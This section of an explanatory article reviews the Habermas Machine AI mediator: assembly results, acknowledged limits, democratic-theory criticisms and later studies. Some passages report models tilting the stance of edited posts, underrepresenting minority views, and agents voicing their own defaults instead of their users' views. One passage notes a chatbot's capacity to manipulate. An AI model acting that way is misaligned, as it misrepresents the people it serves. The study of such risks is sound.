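Although the minority gained influence over the wording of the statements, people's views more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. On average, participants' ratings also shifted towards the side that had been larger at the start. Both effects are possible because a statement can give space to an objection and still reject it, as the one on compulsory voting did.

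The researchers checked whether people had moved towards the majority just because they had read more statements on its side, and found no relationship (p = 0.37). This is weak evidence against this explanation, since errors in placing texts on the line would make a real relationship harder to detect.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing site. To test the system on a more representative sample, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 UK residents who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023.

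Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had, and group agreement rose again. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also look for shifts across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of a common shift on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
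| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (p < 0.001 for both), but the authors call it more marginal for the other three. The analysis was exploratory, and testing nine questions raises the odds that one will show a shift by chance. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

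A language model with a political slant could push every group in the same direction. The researchers tested for this by checking whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned towards "agree". They found no significant link (p = 0.15).

Unlike a typical citizens' assembly, the event gave participants no time to learn about the subject or question experts before they deliberated. The shifts therefore show what people concluded from one another's opinions, without new evidence from outside the group.

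### Limits the authors acknowledge

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed or harmful opinions can lead to statements that are too. They recommend using the system only within a larger process that selects participants carefully. All their participants lived in the UK and discussed British issues. The researchers expect similar results elsewhere but have not tested this.

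In an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), Summerfield said that the system would never replace face-to-face deliberation, in which people often develop empathy for one another. He also said that when the team fed the model silly, irrelevant messages, it mostly ignored them. The team did not try politically toxic ones.

Summerfield stressed that the model gives every participant equal weight. The voting rule does, but a reward model predicts the votes in the simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Their votes would count equally, but the machine might cast them for the wrong draft. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted preferences so that they can correct them. It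 also notes that nothing in the drafting model ensures that the 16 drafts cover the group's range of views.

The authors' notion of "common ground" is also looser than full agreement. It can include statements that people accept as a basis for further discussion without deeply believing them, and the authors suggest that some people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair. But participants were asked whether they personally agreed with the statement, so the scores can't separate acceptance of a fair process from agreement with the content.

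The experiments also used groups of no more than five people. A newer model could process a thousand opinions at once, but the essay warns that optimizing for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a text reflected a thousand views. The essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could inspect the statements at every level.

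The procedure relies on people writing what they really think. With repeated use, some might learn to word their opinions or critiques to sway the result, and the researchers call for work on how to detect or discourage this. Participants in these experiments had little reason to try, because no policy depended on the outcome.

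## Objections to the Habermas Machine, the replies and later tests

Most published criticism of the Habermas Machine is about the idea of democracy behind it rather than its statistics. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls the findings statistically sound but argues that the system leaves out much of what makes deliberation valuable. Political theorists have made similar arguments, and some question whether Google should be building such a tool.

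### Whether private writing counts as deliberation

In what Habermas calls communicative action, people try to reach an understanding by giving each other reasons, which everyone is free to accept or reject. He distinguishes this from strategic action, in which people only try to get their way. If someone proposes a lower speed limit and a neighbour asks why, communicative action requires the proposer to give a reason the neighbour could accept, and to be willing to rethink the proposal if the reason fails.

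Participants in the Habermas Machine criticize a text that none of them wrote, and no other participant has to answer their criticism. Sætra compares them to people in separate pods who talk only to a machine. He argues that the friction the machine removes is useful, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, compares the system with an essay Habermas published in 2022. In condensed form, the main contrasts are:

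| Habermas | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|
| People argue over competing positions | A model predicts people's preferences from what they write in private |
| Discussion may end without agreement | Every round ends with a winning statement |
| Any decision may be wrong and stays open to challenge | The process treats the final statement as its result |
| People may dispute any topic, and the procedure itself | Researchers and a language model choose the topics, and participants can't change the procedure |

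Palomo Hernández also objects that the system takes people's preferences as given and searches for the text that fits them best, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to want. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens". Reber, in *AI and Deliberation*, thinks the system is misnamed and is closer to a sophisticated survey.

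The experiments partly address this objection by showing that preferences changed. Group agreement rose after mediation but not after people silently read each other's opinions. The critics accept that some people changed their minds, but attribute this to an algorithm's estimate of what they would find acceptable rather than to their peers' arguments. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the group statements contained the peers' arguments in the model's words.

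Sætra also points out that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues agree that private mediation may lose these benefits, but cite surveys from the original experiments in which participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pressured to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers suggest that participants did more than fill in a survey, but don't show what they thought of each other.

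The essay's main defence is that some loss of personal contact might be worth it if AI mediation could include many more of the people a decision affects than a face-to-face discussion does. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic processes struggle to combine equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. An election offers the first two, and a well-run citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation to a few hundred people at most. The authors consider it an open empirical question whether trust between participants is needed for a good proposal, or for people to accept it later. Palomo Hernández replies that adding participants does not scale up deliberation if they no longer exchange arguments.

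Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about how much of deliberation happens between people. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) review both sides in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. The philosopher Robert Goodin holds that much of deliberation happens "within", as people privately weigh what they have learned. In a study of citizens' juries, jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already believe, and need others to challenge them. The Habermas Machine falls between these positions because participants write alone but must then respond to a text that includes opposing views.

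Li and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and MIT that includes Bakker, tested a way to use AI without replacing the conversation. They put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, by live text chat. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and avoided giving opinions, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. A language model then scored the discussions on an index derived from Habermas's ethics. Discussions scored higher when participants justified their claims, respected counterarguments and tried to build consensus.

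Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group scored higher than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. Chatbot users also reported more empathy for opponents before the discussion began.

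Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and graded the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to habits it had encouraged. The researchers found that its scores agreed well with another model's and with human checks on 108 messages. The experiment did not compare the chatbot with the Habermas Machine, but it suggests that a designer who accepts Sætra's criticism could still use AI to prepare people to talk to each other.

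### Agreement and open conflict

Other critics would object even if participants did talk to each other. Theorists such as Chantal Mouffe regard conflict as a permanent part of politics, not a misunderstanding that better discussion could clear up. On this view, five people may endorse a statement on the minimum wage while employers and low-paid workers still want different things. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such conflicts need political parties, trade unions and social movements, which can challenge those in power. A process that consults people individually and seeks wording they all accept leaves these organizations out.

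Farrell and Han's *AI and Democratic Publics* is similarly sceptical that AI could scale up small representative assemblies, and calls the idea behind such assemblies attractive but implausible. *Science* published the Habermas Machine alongside a commentary by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). Responding to three studies of individual behaviour, they call for "an equal focus on political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites" (quoted in Ball, *Can science save democracy?*). They criticise what all three studies leave out, and do not address whether this form of mediation works.

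Habermas's views support the Habermas Machine less than its name suggests. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas described consensus as "unattainable" and thought that honest argument requires openness to agreement but doesn't have to end in agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe worries that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

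However, Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the design prevents a group from ending without agreement. The voting rule always picks a winning text, but participants can say that they reject it. Fewer than four in ten groups in the first cohort ended up unanimous on the underlying question, and Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people may still hold different views after deliberation.

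*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system's prompt could ask for areas of disagreement instead of a consensus statement. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a vote or negotiation. Reporting disagreement would meet part of the objection, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who want parties and unions to be involved. The published experiments tested only statements written to win endorsement.

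### Whether vague wording produces the agreement

A mediator can also win approval by being vague. Everyone may endorse "fair immigration rules" but disagree about how to apply them in every case. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this possibility on data from the Habermas Machine experiments. Bakker co-wrote both this paper and the original.

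They measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text implies. Each rater considers a specific case and answers two questions: does the text permit it, and does the text prohibit it? The rater's judgment x is 1 for a clear "permits", 0 for a clear "prohibits", and 0.5 if the answers don't settle the matter. For example, a rule against using AI for homework neither clearly permits nor prohibits asking AI to quiz you on course material. With x̄ as the average judgment of all raters, the ambiguity for one case is

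d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

If 27 of 30 raters say the text permits the case and three say it doesn't, x̄ is 0.9 and d is 0.36. d reaches its maximum of 1 when the raters split evenly or when none of them can tell whether the text permits the case. The text's overall score is the average across cases.

Dong and colleagues scored roughly 70 group statements on each of eight topics, using language models to generate the cases and simulate the raters. In groups with both supporters and opponents of the position under discussion, vaguer statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while the share who disagreed changed only modestly. In four public consultations on Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements, ambiguity was not significantly associated with support from both opposing camps.

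The team had expected ambiguity to help, but the results are evidence against the suspicion that the machine's most popular statements succeed by saying little. The measure is rough, however. In a test of 20 policies on campus speech, its simulated raters agreed only moderately with real ones (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the researchers did not check them against people on the Habermas Machine's topics. The scores also compare texts only within a set, so they can't show whether the machine's statements are vaguer overall than those a human mediator would write.

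### The comparison with human mediators

Press coverage of the 2024 paper ranged from enthusiastic to guarded. Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* credited the system with an "uncanny knack" for finding common ground in culture wars. An *MIT Technology Review* article said it would not replace human mediators any time soon. Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing citizens by lot, excerpted that article in *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). The blog's headline is misleading, since the Nobel prize was for an unrelated DeepMind project on predicting the structure of proteins.

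Caution is justified because the machine only narrowly beat briefly trained volunteers, not professionals. Tessler and colleagues don't claim that it beats skilled mediators, and they suggest that human facilitators could use its statements as drafts.

There appears to be no published test of the Habermas Machine against experienced professionals working in their usual way, and other comparisons don't fill this gap. The 2026 essay cites a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with human moderators, but moderating a conversation is a different job from writing a text that opponents will endorse. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediation with human mediation and with none, but its 50 human mediators came from the same crowdsourcing site as the disputants.

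### Facts, questions and model bias

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group's endorsement can make a shared error look like a considered judgment. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues propose giving participants better information through expert testimony, vetted briefing material, or an AI system that answers questions during the process. They also cite early evidence that a broadly similar tool can improve the fact-checking notes users write on the social network X.

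Each of these additions gives more power to whoever selects the facts. The essay acknowledges that attempts to improve a discussion could silence minority views, and that a chatbot that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them. An organizer therefore can't remove the risk of misinformation without some risk of steering the discussion.

Choosing the questions is another way to steer. Palomo Hernández objects that the researchers and their language model set the agenda. The example questions the researchers gave the model included one about horoscopes and one about whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, where "further" may suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández notes that the list could have included regulating large technology companies instead. The argument is that members of a democracy should control the agenda themselves. But this objection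 applies more to the experiments than to the software, since participants could choose their own questions and still use the machine, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges.

Bias in the model is harder to avoid. The team did not train the mediator to endorse a view, as Jarrett and colleagues note, but a model can tilt a text without such training. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when the language model Gemma 3 "improved" people's social media posts under instructions to preserve their meaning, it shifted the posts' stance on every topic tested, and towards "in favor" on all of them except atheism. Most other models behaved similarly. The shifts tended to match the opinions the models gave when asked directly (r = 0.41).

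A model that merges five opinions has even more freedom than one that edits a single post. The vote among drafts provides some protection, but it can't remove a tilt that all 16 drafts share. The 2024 team found no effect of slanted statements on people's views, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. A small tilt would matter more if one company's model mediated thousands of groups.

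*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summarization on a larger scale, with 18 language models, 3,000 opinions about ten questions and 4,500 human judgments of the summaries. The models systematically underrepresented minority positions. In the Habermas Machine's small groups, minorities had at least proportional weight in the text, but participants could object and see a revision, so a process that skips this step to save time may not get the same result.

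Participants might also try to steer the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis that uses opinions from the DeepMind experiments, finds that strategically written input can sway off-the-shelf language models and that defences reduce this effect. The thesis does not test the Habermas Machine itself.

### A private company as mediator

Even an accurate, unbiased statement might lack authority. Oleart and Palomo Hernández cite the philosopher Daniel Innerarity's view that democratic decisions are legitimate because the people authorized them, not because the decisions are good. Nobody elected Google to mediate public debate, and Habermas himself blamed the market power of large internet companies for damaging public discussion.

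Palomo Hernández suggests that research like this also works as marketing, because the public may demand less regulation if it comes to associate AI with social harmony. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this "citizenwashing" and compare it with what they saw at a 2023 European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds. The organizers gave participants virtual-reality goggles, and the panel recommended close cooperation with private companies. Neither article offers evidence that Google's commercial interests shaped the design of the Habermas Machine. Their stronger argument is that the public shouldn't have to rely on a company's good faith.

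The replies here are less complete than elsewhere. Tessler and colleagues present the machine's output as a proposal that participants can reject, and recommend tools to let people inspect how the machine weighed their views. They have published their questions and data. But their essay leaves open who should train and run such a system, and whether the public would still trust it in a real political fight. According to Oleart and Palomo Hernández, the designers say they don't intend to use the machine publicly. This makes these questions less urgent for Google than for others who build similar systems.

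Someone could also use a group statement to claim a consensus that doesn't exist, a danger that Bakker and colleagues recognized in 2022. In the virtual citizens' assembly, for example, participants endorsed their groups' statements, but support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose only to 51%. A politician who quoted one of the statements as the will of the assembly would hide an almost even split. Publishing the level of support and the remaining objections alongside each statement would make such misuse harder.

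Sætra fears that people will scrutinize a statement less if they think a machine is neutral. The concern is reasonable, since outsiders judged the machine's statements less likely than the mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion. But the experiments did not test whether people read them less critically. AI mediation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. If this reluctance is stronger in some groups than in others, AI mediation could make participation less equal, even if the system treats those who take part fairly.

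### Newer models and public use

Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025 that only the design team had run the Habermas Machine. No replication with new participants appears to have been published since then, nor any account of a government or civic group using the system for a real decision. Later evidence comes from new analyses of the original data and from systems that borrow parts of the design.

It is also unclear whether a current chatbot could do the same job without special training. The 2026 essay reports that, at the time of the original study, the machine's small reward model predicted people's preferences better than a large, state-of-the-art model because the team had trained it on people's rankings. Models have improved greatly since. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had ChatGPT and two other models write consensus proposals, but judged them by how closely the texts resembled one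 another, which doesn't show whether the people concerned would agree.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a public trial, a website where AI agents deliberate for their users. The team again includes Bakker. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins debates, often while the user is away. Agents can write candidate statements as well as rank them, so the choice no longer depends on one drafting model. The Schulze method picks the winner, and users can correct anything their agent has written. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

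The agents' opinions were often suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same debate, where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. Opinions written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without such an interview began with the same words, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar. The researchers suspect that the models were supplying their own default views instead of using what they knew about the person.

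Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement on ten of the site's debates, with two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something they could act on. Statements that the agents could most readily recognize as their own tended to be less useful for drafting a policy. If human judges confirm this, high endorsement will be a poor guide to whether a group has agreed on anything a government could carry out.
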